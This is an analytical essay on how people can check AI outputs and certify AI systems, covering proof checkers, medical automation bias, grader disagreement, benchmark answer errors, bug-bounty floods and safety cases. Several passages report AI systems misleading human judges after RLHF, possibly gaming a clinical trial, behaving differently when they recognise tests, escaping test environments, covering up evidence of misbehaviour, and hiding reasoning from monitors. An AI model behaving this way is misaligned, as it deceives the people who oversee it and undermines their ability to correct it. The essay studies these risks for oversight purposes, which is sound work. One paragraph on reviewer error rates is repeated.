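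Proof checkers do very well on these criteria. The kernel performs the same simple task on every proof, so its record on old theorems is a good guide to new ones. AI-written proofs in ordinary prose do much worse, as the eleven flawed preprints show. Translating theorems into Lean falls in between. AI systems have done it on a large scale for less than a year, and Hansen's team found that the code can differ from the text in ways the developer's announcement did not mention.

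People can know that a theorem is true without understanding its proof, as long as someone understands the statement and the checker is reliable. This goes a little beyond Hardwig, who thought that a chain of people trusting one another had to end with someone who has the evidence. For the Yang–Mills theorem, the chain may end with a computer that has checked the proof and five people who understand the statement.

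### What the Fields Medallists want to protect

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that AI companies treat solving them as a contest, when it is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*). They also warned that a faster flow of mathematical claims, true and false, could make the claims harder to check and connect with earlier work, according to Crónica's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026).

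Formal proofs could ease the first of these difficulties but do little for the second. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the quantum information theorist Henry Yuen describes reading an OpenAI proof that began where one of his own papers had stopped. He presumed it was correct because OpenAI had apparently formalised it, but he still expected to need time to digest it. He could already see that it used techniques probably familiar to specialists in another branch of mathematics. Someone has to notice such connections before other people can reuse the ideas, and a proof checker's output does not identify them.

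Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, and that the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, which no individual can fully absorb. His employer competes in the race that the medallists criticise, but the point is sound. It is also limited, because different people understand different parts of the classification and can explain them to anyone who finds a problem.

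The other critic, Levent Doğan of LMU Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but he finds it strange for mathematicians to blame machines for being productive. Universities have always rewarded people for publishing papers, and he thinks the medallists missed a chance to change that. His criticism of the declaration is fair, but it isn't a reason to think the main claim is wrong.

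### Tao's cancer drug

Terence Tao, one of the 25, tried to show in an October lecture that understanding also matters outside mathematics. He described a hypothetical cancer treatment, produced by an AI system, that had a formal certificate of correctness and had succeeded in a phase 3 trial (the large trial that normally comes before approval). He asked how comfortable people would be with the treatment if no human understood how the system had found it.

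The oncologist Vinay Prasad replied in *Terrence Tao does not understand cancer medicine* that we can be very comfortable with such a drug. He argued that every patient would want a drug with that record, and that doctors already use many drugs, including the general anaesthetic sevoflurane, without fully knowing how they work. He is right if the trial was sound, because a good trial directly measures whether patients live longer, and patients can benefit from the drug without a theory of how it works.

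But the trial may not be sound. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2026), in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, thinks Tao's example depends on the possibility that the AI system passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. Prasad accepts in *Can AI ‘hack’ a cancer clinical trial* that this could happen. One method he describes is to use a drug so unpleasant that the sickest patients stop coming for scans. For example, cancer might grow within a year in 50 of 100 patients who take a useless drug, and in 50 of 100 who don't. If 20 of the 50 patients whose cancer grows on the drug miss their scans and the analysts leave them out, the trial records growth in 30 of 80 patients, or about 38%, and the drug seems to work.

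Prasad adds that people already run misleading trials without AI. That is a good reason to improve trials, but it does little to ease concerns about AI. A system that searches a huge number of compounds for one that will pass a trial could find this sort of drug without anyone intending it. Similarly, the programmer proved her theorem about the budget without showing that the agent stayed within it. In both cases, what was tested differs slightly from what people care about. Someone who understood how the drug was supposed to work would have a separate reason to doubt the trial.

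The formal certificate would add little, because it could only cover a mathematical model of the disease. Prasad himself says that nobody knows how the human body works, so nobody could confirm that the model matched the body.

Hullman argues that defenders of understanding lose the debate when they present it as a state of mind, which seems optional compared with a cure. She cares more about accountability, meaning that someone can explain what a claim rests on and respond to challenges. She grants that people can cleanly separate correctness from understanding in mathematics, but not in medicine, because a treatment that passed its trial can still harm people later. Doctors would then need to know which assumption had failed and which other patients were at risk, and they could not learn this from a certificate that nobody could explain.

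## Judging outputs that only people can check

Someone who knows the subject has to read an AI system's output and decide whether a treatment suits a patient, a research paper deserves to be published, or a fault in a program matters, because no proof checker can confirm these things. Most experiments on how well experts do this come from medicine. Experts with AI advice usually do better than experts without it, but they often fail to notice when the advice is wrong.

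### What a missed error costs

If 100 of 1,000 AI outputs are wrong, a reviewer might catch 70 of the wrong ones and pass 855 of the 900 right ones. Of the 885 outputs that pass, 30 are wrong, or 3.4%. Her review cuts the error rate by about two-thirds but also rejects 45 good outputs.

A reviewer might check 1,000 AI outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and approve 855 of the 900 correct ones. If she catches 70 of the wrong outputs, 30 of the 885 she approves are wrong, or 3.4%. If she catches only 35, she approves 920 outputs and 65 of them are wrong, or 7.1%. Her overall accuracy falls only from 92.5% to 89%, but people who rely on her approval meet about twice as many errors. A study that reports only reviewers' overall accuracy can therefore hide the share of approved outputs that are wrong, which is the number that matters most.

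Catching 35 in 100 is not an especially pessimistic assumption. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. The researchers had put an inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission into four of the drafts. Only five to seven of the 20 doctors (25% to 35%) dealt with the errors adequately, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe. They might have read more carefully with real patients, though they might also have had less time.

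### Doctors who defer to wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* considers a study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of it. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience reduced the effect of the wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong, while very experienced ones fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

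A much larger trial found far less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with help from a real AI model, which was wrong in 120 of them. Twelve readings, a tenth of those 120 and 0.2% of the total, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the model's error.

The two studies measure harm differently, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. Part of it may arise because Dratsch's team chose which suggestions to falsify, while a real model probably makes many of its mistakes on difficult slides, which some pathologists would have misread anyway. A good model also causes less harm because it is seldom wrong. But *First, do NOHARM* (2025) warns that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the remaining errors, because they get used to the system being right.

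Teaching doctors about AI does not seem to be enough to protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, whose participants had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers inserted serious errors into the advice for one group, and that group's diagnostic reasoning scored significantly lower. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so the course may have helped somewhat.

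AI advice can still help doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

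The paper's figures also imply that the doctors would have scored about five points higher by accepting every answer the AI system gave, since it was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). They accepted some bad advice, but they also rejected too much good advice. A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), had a similar result. Doctors who worked with AI made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that they did better than the AI alone.

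A hospital could still have good reasons to keep the doctor. An exam question supplies all the relevant facts, whereas a doctor may have to notice that a patient has left something out. Some mistakes also do much more damage than others, and an average score treats them alike. But requiring a person to approve each output does not guarantee that fewer errors get through, and a government that makes this a rule should test whether it works.

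### How often experts agree

Counting missed errors requires agreement on which outputs are wrong, and in medicine qualified people often disagree. The largest body of data on this disagreement comes from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025 for testing AI systems. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for good answers across 5,000 conversations, such as whether the answer directs an emergency patient to hospital or asks for missing information.

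OpenAI then had physicians apply some of the criteria to AI answers. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 grades from 186 physicians. Each grade records whether one answer met one criterion. Usually two physicians judged the same answer against the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Pairs of physicians agreed about 78% of the time, but much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two people who passed that share at random would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). The physicians therefore got less than halfway from chance to complete agreement. The HealthBench team used a different measure, on which agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%.

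Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, while differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the other 81.8% to the particular case and treat it as mostly disagreement. This overstates the disagreement, because the 81.8% includes real differences in the quality of the answers, which their statistical model has no term for.

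In their analysis, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high for conversations that lacked context or had ambiguous wording as for conversations with no uncertainty. The odds were no higher when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. Organisers could therefore reduce disagreement by giving graders fuller cases, but only a little, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

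Physicians disagreed about each other's work long before they began to grade AI. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examining breast biopsies reached the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for one borderline category. A regulator that has a single physician grade an AI system's answers should expect a second physician to reverse about one grade in five.

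### When the experts' answers are wrong

Tests of AI systems often treat an expert's answer as the truth. Rein, Hou and colleagues tested this assumption in 2023 when they built *GPQA*, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field agreed with the official answer 65% of the time, or 74% after the team discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average.

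The best AI models now score about 95% on the most carefully vetted part of GPQA, so test-makers have had to find harder questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500, written by specialists from around the world. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used its own agent and independent experts to audit the 321 chemistry and biology questions that contained only text (Ríos, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). It concluded that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

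Specialists got many answers wrong in their own fields partly because reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The organisers also kept only questions that leading AI models had failed, which probably made the problem worse.

Suppose specialists write 1,000 questions and give wrong official answers to 50 of them. Models answer 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly and fail the other 190. They are also marked wrong on all 50 faulty questions, because their answers don't match the official ones. If the exam keeps only the questions that models fail, it has 240 questions, and 21% of them have wrong official answers, although the specialists were wrong only 5% of the time. Anyone who selects questions on which experts and AI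 systems disagree will collect the experts' mistakes along with the systems' mistakes.

The audit also has weaknesses, since published papers can be wrong and FutureHouse relied partly on its own product. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam, later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%, or 25% by a stricter count, both of which are still high for an answer key.

### Grading research papers

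Research is harder to grade than an exam because it has no official answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who had written those papers, and were therefore unusually well-informed judges, then reviewed what the agents wrote as if it were a conference submission.

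The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they dropped their most promising ideas after small tests and presented weak negative results as findings. One reviewer called it "a huge leap" to draw a general conclusion from a few failed attempts. A second run, with a different model and different software around it, had nearly all the same faults.

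The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approach to the same question, so they may have been harsh. But AI reviewers had no rival paper to defend and still raised many of the same objections, which suggests that any bias did not decide the outcome. Two papers are too few to show how agents perform in general, and more capable models have come out since.

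The usual alternative is to send papers to reviewers who don't know who wrote them. This avoids one bias but adds a lot of randomness to the decisions. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two separate committees judge the same submissions. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. These figures imply that each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the papers. Committees that picked a quarter at random would have disagreed on 37.5% of them, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by much.

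An AI system that gets a paper accepted is easy to overrate. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and doesn't have to mention the others.

Reviewers can also miss serious errors in high-profile papers. In 2023, researchers reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had made 41 new inorganic compounds in less than three weeks. Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) recount in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* that the chemist Robert Palgrave criticised the work on social media, and that he and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. *Nature* published a formal correction in 2026, more than two years after the paper. Experts did find the problem, but they were outsiders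 who had chosen to look.

### Answers that convince reviewers

A reviewer can also miss an AI system's errors because training has made the system persuasive. Post-training commonly uses people's ratings of a model's answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. If raters can't tell that an answer is wrong, training rewards the model for convincing them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches models to mislead people. They asked people to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts, and programs it wrote to a specification, before and after this training. Judges usually had between three and ten minutes. The training did not make the model better at either task, but the judges' false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs they approved,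 rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs. People with more time might have caught more errors, but many doctors and editors have less than ten minutes for such checks.

Other studies have identified features of an answer, such as explanations, that persuade people whether or not the answer is right. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. It also cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians a picture of what the AI had relied on did not remove the harm.

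Evidence from 2026 suggests that citations can have a similar effect. Chanda and colleagues looked at the 48 cases in which a doctor first answered correctly and the AI system then gave a wrong answer. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the system's sources supported the wrong one, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers would seem well supported, so some of those 23 questions may have been harder. Citations were also useful on the whole, since doctors were much more likely to adopt the system's correct answers when a source seemed to support them. A source is good evidence if it actually supports the system's answer and applies to the patient, but checking this takes longer than noticing that a source is there.

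### Who tests the judge?

Researchers can't measure how many errors a reviewer misses unless they know which outputs are wrong, and they are using a reviewer because they have no other way to tell. The philosophy paper *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* calls this a "vicious justificatory circle" and describes it for AI systems that filter misinformation. A filter's designers can know that the items it removed were false only if they know the filter is reliable, which they can establish only by knowing that the items were false. The same problem arises when a physician grades AI answers.

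The paper gives several reasons why treating expert consensus as the truth does not solve the problem. Experts sometimes accept a common position for practical reasons while still doubting it, a majority may have left out the people who disagree, and a consensus can change. Some conclusions are very unlikely to change, such as that DNA is a double helix, but these tend to answer the easier questions, so a reviewer who gets them all right has not shown that she can judge a disputed one.

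The objection shows only that testing a judge requires knowing some of the right answers, and people can sometimes learn those without relying on the judge. The simplest way is to plant errors. The researchers who studied the doctors' messages knew that four drafts were faulty because they had put the errors in themselves, and they did not need to know whether the other 14 were perfect. But real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. Another way is to wait for a biopsy or a patient's recovery, which can show who was right, though sometimes too late to help the patient.

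Researchers can also estimate the number of missed errors by comparing two reviewers who work separately. Say one reviewer finds 60 errors and another finds 50, and 30 of the errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the 60 errors the first one found, so she probably found about half of all the errors, which suggests a total of about 100. Together they found 80, so they missed about 20. Somebody still has to confirm that the 80 are real errors, which is usually easier than finding them.

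The estimate also depends on the reviewers missing different errors. If both overlook the same fluent and well-referenced mistakes, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. With 45 errors in common instead of 30, the estimated total falls to 67, barely above the 65 they found between them. Two physicians with the same training may therefore give false reassurance, as may two AI systems trained on the same data.

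*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* favors letting many people contest a claim over giving one body the final word. The A-Lab case supports this, since a critic on social media started the correction. The approach works less well for an ordinary patient's scan, because no outsider will examine it.

### Help from other AI systems

If people struggle to judge an AI output, another AI system might help. In one well-known proposal, *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which one has won. Proponents hope that false claims are harder to defend than to attack, so that a judge who could not find a flaw alone will recognise it once an opponent points it out.

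Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) that short exchanges of human-written arguments did not make judges more accurate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues got a much better result with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. People who judged debates were right 88% of the time, against 60% for people with no help.

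The judges had an important advantage because a program confirmed that the debaters' quotations from the story were genuine. A debate about whether a patient should have surgery has no comparable text. The two sides could cite real studies that point in different directions, and Chanda and colleagues' experiment with doctors shows how persuasive an apparently relevant source can be.

AI systems can also do the grading. Borgohain and Mariathas report that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians on HealthBench about as well as physicians agreed with one another. This makes it a cheap substitute for one more physician. But it could make the same mistakes as the physicians, and matching people who often disagree is a low standard.

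AI reviewers did less well as guides to research. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment sent their drafts to several AI reviewers. Most were critical, and they found many of the faults that human experts later found. But they listed the serious faults among many trivial ones, and the agents treated all the faults as about equally important. One lenient reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. Since both papers were bad, we can't tell from the experiment whether the critical reviewers would have recognised a good one.

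As in mathematics, an AI reviewer is probably most useful when it points out a specific fault that a person can confirm. If it reports that a dose is ten times too high, a doctor can check the dose in a minute without trusting the reviewer.

### More outputs than reviewers

Even a good method of review fails if outputs arrive faster than people can read them. This problem appeared early in software security because many companies pay outsiders to report faults in their programs, and AI has made those reports very easy to write. The developers of curl, a data-transfer tool, suspended their paid reporting scheme in January 2026. At Bugcrowd, which runs such schemes for other companies, submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

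On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of faults in its open-source products. It blamed a large rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. Markovic (2026) writes in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the invalid reports had overwhelmed the people reviewing them. The pause does not cover reports already received or reports about the supply chain, meaning the outside components and tools used in the software. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

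A flood like this makes a reviewer's approvals much less reliable, even if her skill doesn't change. Suppose the reviewer who caught 70% of wrong outputs and passed 95% of right ones now receives 1,000 reports, of which 950 are wrong, a figure chosen only to illustrate "the vast majority". She passes 285 wrong reports and about 48 right ones, so 86% of what she approves is wrong, compared with 3.4% before. If each report takes her half an hour, she spends more than ten hours for every valid report she approves.

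Many of the bad reports looked plausible. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes two kinds that Google had been receiving by March. Some gave invented accounts of how an attacker could trigger a fault. Others identified real coding mistakes in parts of a program that never run, where they could do little harm. To reject the second kind, a reviewer has to understand how the whole program works.

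Google responded in March by demanding stronger proof for some reports and ending rewards for certain minor faults. Asking for proof moves much of the work from the reader to the sender, and a machine can check whether a demonstration really breaks into a program. The new rules did not reduce the number of reports enough to prevent the pause in October. Reviewers should still insist on easily tested evidence wherever an output can come with it, and save their judgement for the rest.

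Correct outputs can overwhelm people too. Keverenge reports that GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, considers Google "completely overwhelmed" by the vulnerabilities AI models are finding. According to TechRadar, Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its monthly update of March 2026 and 966 in September's. AI can also write the repairs, but somebody has to check them. When researchers at 1Password tested AI-written repairs in August, about half left at least one way to exploit the flaw.

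Doctors face a version of this problem when they check AI-drafted replies to patients. They have to compare each draft with the patient's record, and correcting a bad draft can take longer than writing a new one. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that used 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors to compare AI drafts with real replies. The main concern is that mistakes can use up the time the drafts were supposed to save.

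Better AI systems would still need checking, and reviewers would spend longer finding each error. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each of 1,000 outputs reads for about 83 hours. If 100 outputs are wrong and she catches 70% of them, she finds one error for a little over every hour of reading. If only 10 are wrong, she finds seven, or one about every 12 hours. Twelve hours is worth spending to find an error that would have killed a patient, but not to find a misspelt name. A hospital could have her read only the outputs that could do serious harm, plus a random sample of the others to check whether the error rate has risen.

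## Whether experts can certify that an AI system is safe or capable

A hospital can learn how often its AI system goes wrong there by checking a random sample of the system's outputs. A regulator usually has to judge the system for all hospitals before any of them uses it. Experts can help by certifying that a named version of the system met a stated standard in tests that resemble a stated use. They can't certify that a leading general-purpose model is safe in general, because none of their methods covers everything such a model might do.

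### What a certificate would have to state

"Safe" and "capable" are too vague to test, so a certificate for a system that drafts replies to patients would need to be specific on five points:

| Item | Too vague to test | Specific enough to test |
|---|---|---|
| System | The company's chatbot | The version of 1 March, with its instructions, search tool and access to patient records |
| Use | Healthcare | Drafting replies in English to adult patients, for a doctor to approve |
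| Standard | Safe | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 drafts contain an error that could seriously harm a patient |
| Confidence | Thoroughly tested | 95%, from 3,000 drafts with no such error, written for randomly chosen real messages |
| Duration | None given | Six months, or until the company changes the model or its tools |

A doctor can say which errors could seriously harm a patient, and a statistician can say how many drafts to check. Deciding whether one such error in 1,000 drafts is acceptable requires a value judgement of the kind Rudner described. A regulator should make that judgement before the tests begin, because testers who choose the standard afterwards can pick one the system has already met.

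Some developers already limit their claims in this way. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of *sabotage*, meaning actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the claim covered both models and future models within a stated scope.

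Other certificates provide much less information about the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists ISO 42001 among the standards that inform the company's approach. That standard covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so a company could meet it and still release a dangerous model.

Capability is easier to certify than safety. A single success shows that a system can solve a problem, and further trials show how reliably it does so. But showing that a system *cannot* do something, such as help a novice make a weapon, is as hard as showing that it is safe, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way.

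### What benchmarks measure

The easiest evidence to get about a system is its score on a benchmark. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but didn't define it clearly. Only 16% of the papers used statistical methods to compare models, so readers often couldn't tell whether a higher score reflected a better model or chance.

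A poor definition of what a benchmark measures can do more damage than a small sample of questions. If a benchmark for harmlessness counts how often a model refuses dangerous requests, a model that refuses everything gets full marks, and adding questions would only make the count of refusals more precise. The review covered researchers' published benchmarks. Companies' private tests may be better, but outsiders can't check them.

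Capability scores can also mislead people who see only the headline figure. The evaluator METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In late 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes for a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes for 80% (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). A certificate that the model "can do five-hour tasks" would mislead most employers unless it also included the success rate.

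The upper end of METR's estimate was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to a shortage of test data. The Decoder says the test covers only 14 samples, though that probably counts only the longer tasks. A model that solved 7 of 14 tasks could plausibly have a true success rate from 23% to 77%.

### How many clean trials are enough

The certificate for patient replies asks for 3,000 clean drafts for the same reason that an agent which obeys 1,000 orders may still fail 3 times in 1,000. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, so they set that chance at 5%:

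(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures per day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
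| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1 |

A computer can run 30,000 trials fairly easily, but people may have to judge the results. At ten minutes per result, one expert would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. One failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 47,000. Requiring 99% confidence instead of 95% would raise it to about 46,000, even with no failures.

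Evaluators can easily break the requirement that trials be independent. Suppose an evaluator writes 300 scenarios and runs each one 100 times, producing 30,000 results. If the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, those results provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials. They can then rule out failure rates above 1 in 100, rather than above 1 in 10,000.

### When tests do not resemble real use

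The formula applies only to situations like the ones the testers sampled. If 1% of real use is unlike anything in the tests, the system might fail every time in that 1%, and its overall failure rate could be just above 1% no matter how many trials it had passed. The testers would do better to find out what that 1% consists of than to run more trials of the same kind.

Leaked answers are one reason a model's benchmark score can differ from its performance on new questions. Suppose a model saw the answers to 20% of a benchmark's questions during training and gets all of those right, but only 70% of the rest. It will score 76% on the benchmark but answer only 70% of a user's new questions correctly. Using ten or twenty times as many questions from the same source would produce the same inflated score.

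Users and tools also change after the test. A hospital might extend the reply system from adults to children, or connect it to the pharmacy so that it can order drugs. The model would be the same one that passed, but the testers would not have examined how it handles children's doses or drug orders. This is why the certificate in the first table lists the tools and lapses when they change.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. If a model recognises 90% of its trials as tests and behaves safely in all of those, then out of 30,000 trials without a failure, only 3,000 are informative about its behaviour elsewhere, and the evaluator may not know which ones.

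Models do not always behave better in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what is being tested. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. A test that ranks models roughly correctly but gets the rates wrong can support a claim that a new model is safer than the old one, but it cannot be used to certify that the new model fails less than once in 10,000 times.

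Developers can also monitor what models do in real use, which removes the mismatch between test conditions and actual use. OpenAI does this and tracks signs of misbehaviour during training. But evidence from real use comes after people have been exposed to the risk, so a regulator can more easily use it to renew a certificate than to grant the first one.

### Attempts to provoke failures, and audits

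Random trials are an inefficient way to find rare failures, so experts also try to cause them, a practice called *red-teaming*. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents in early 2026. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had carried out a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

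When red-teamers make an AI system fail, they show that the failure is possible but not how common it is, because they were looking for it. OpenAI now uses AI agents for some of this work, and РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* notes that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources.

An exercise that finds no flaws is harder to interpret, since the system may be sound or the team may be weak. Organisers could test the team by planting some flaws, as the researchers did with the doctors' messages. If the team finds nine of ten planted flaws and no others, that is better evidence that the system is sound than an untested team finding nothing.

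Auditors examine a company's records as well as its models. They can establish whether the company ran the tests it promised and what it did when a model failed them, but they depend on the records being complete. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so companies should protect their logging tools as carefully as any other part of their security.

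Auditors sometimes have to take the company's word as well. METR's independent assessment of GPT-5 in 2025 relied partly on OpenAI's own answers to a checklist. After reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report later that year, METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

### Safety cases

None of these methods is enough alone, so experts need a way to combine the results. One way is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so a reviewer can see what the conclusion depends on.

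On 28 September 2026 OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, although OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. It makes sense to start during training, because several models had escaped from test environments that summer before anyone decided to release them.

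In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves between stages. Two days earlier, the company had signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee level that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

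One of the four, Apollo Research, has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It is investigating whether models could secretly work against the company, and its plan is close to a small safety case, with four claims to test:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards.
2. Demanding tests and red-teaming do not get models to attempt it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
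4. If a model did attempt it, monitors could detect the reasoning behind the attempt.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model can work against its developer without leaving any trace in its written reasoning, a record with no known attempts is weak evidence that there were none. The second claim depends on whether the model recognises the tests. A reviewer can examine these connections directly in a safety case, whereas a list of separate test scores would not show them.

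Apollo will publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused.

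Outside experts can examine a written argument and reject it. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI automating research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report relied partly on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse. It also drew on test results and internal monitoring that the public could not see, so only experts with access to that material could check the whole argument.

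### Evidence from inside the model

The methods discussed so far use a model's behavior to infer what it is like. *Interpretability* research studies the computations inside the model. If researchers could fully understand those computations, they might find a disposition to deceive without waiting for a situation that triggers it. A certificate would then depend much less on whether the tests resembled real use.

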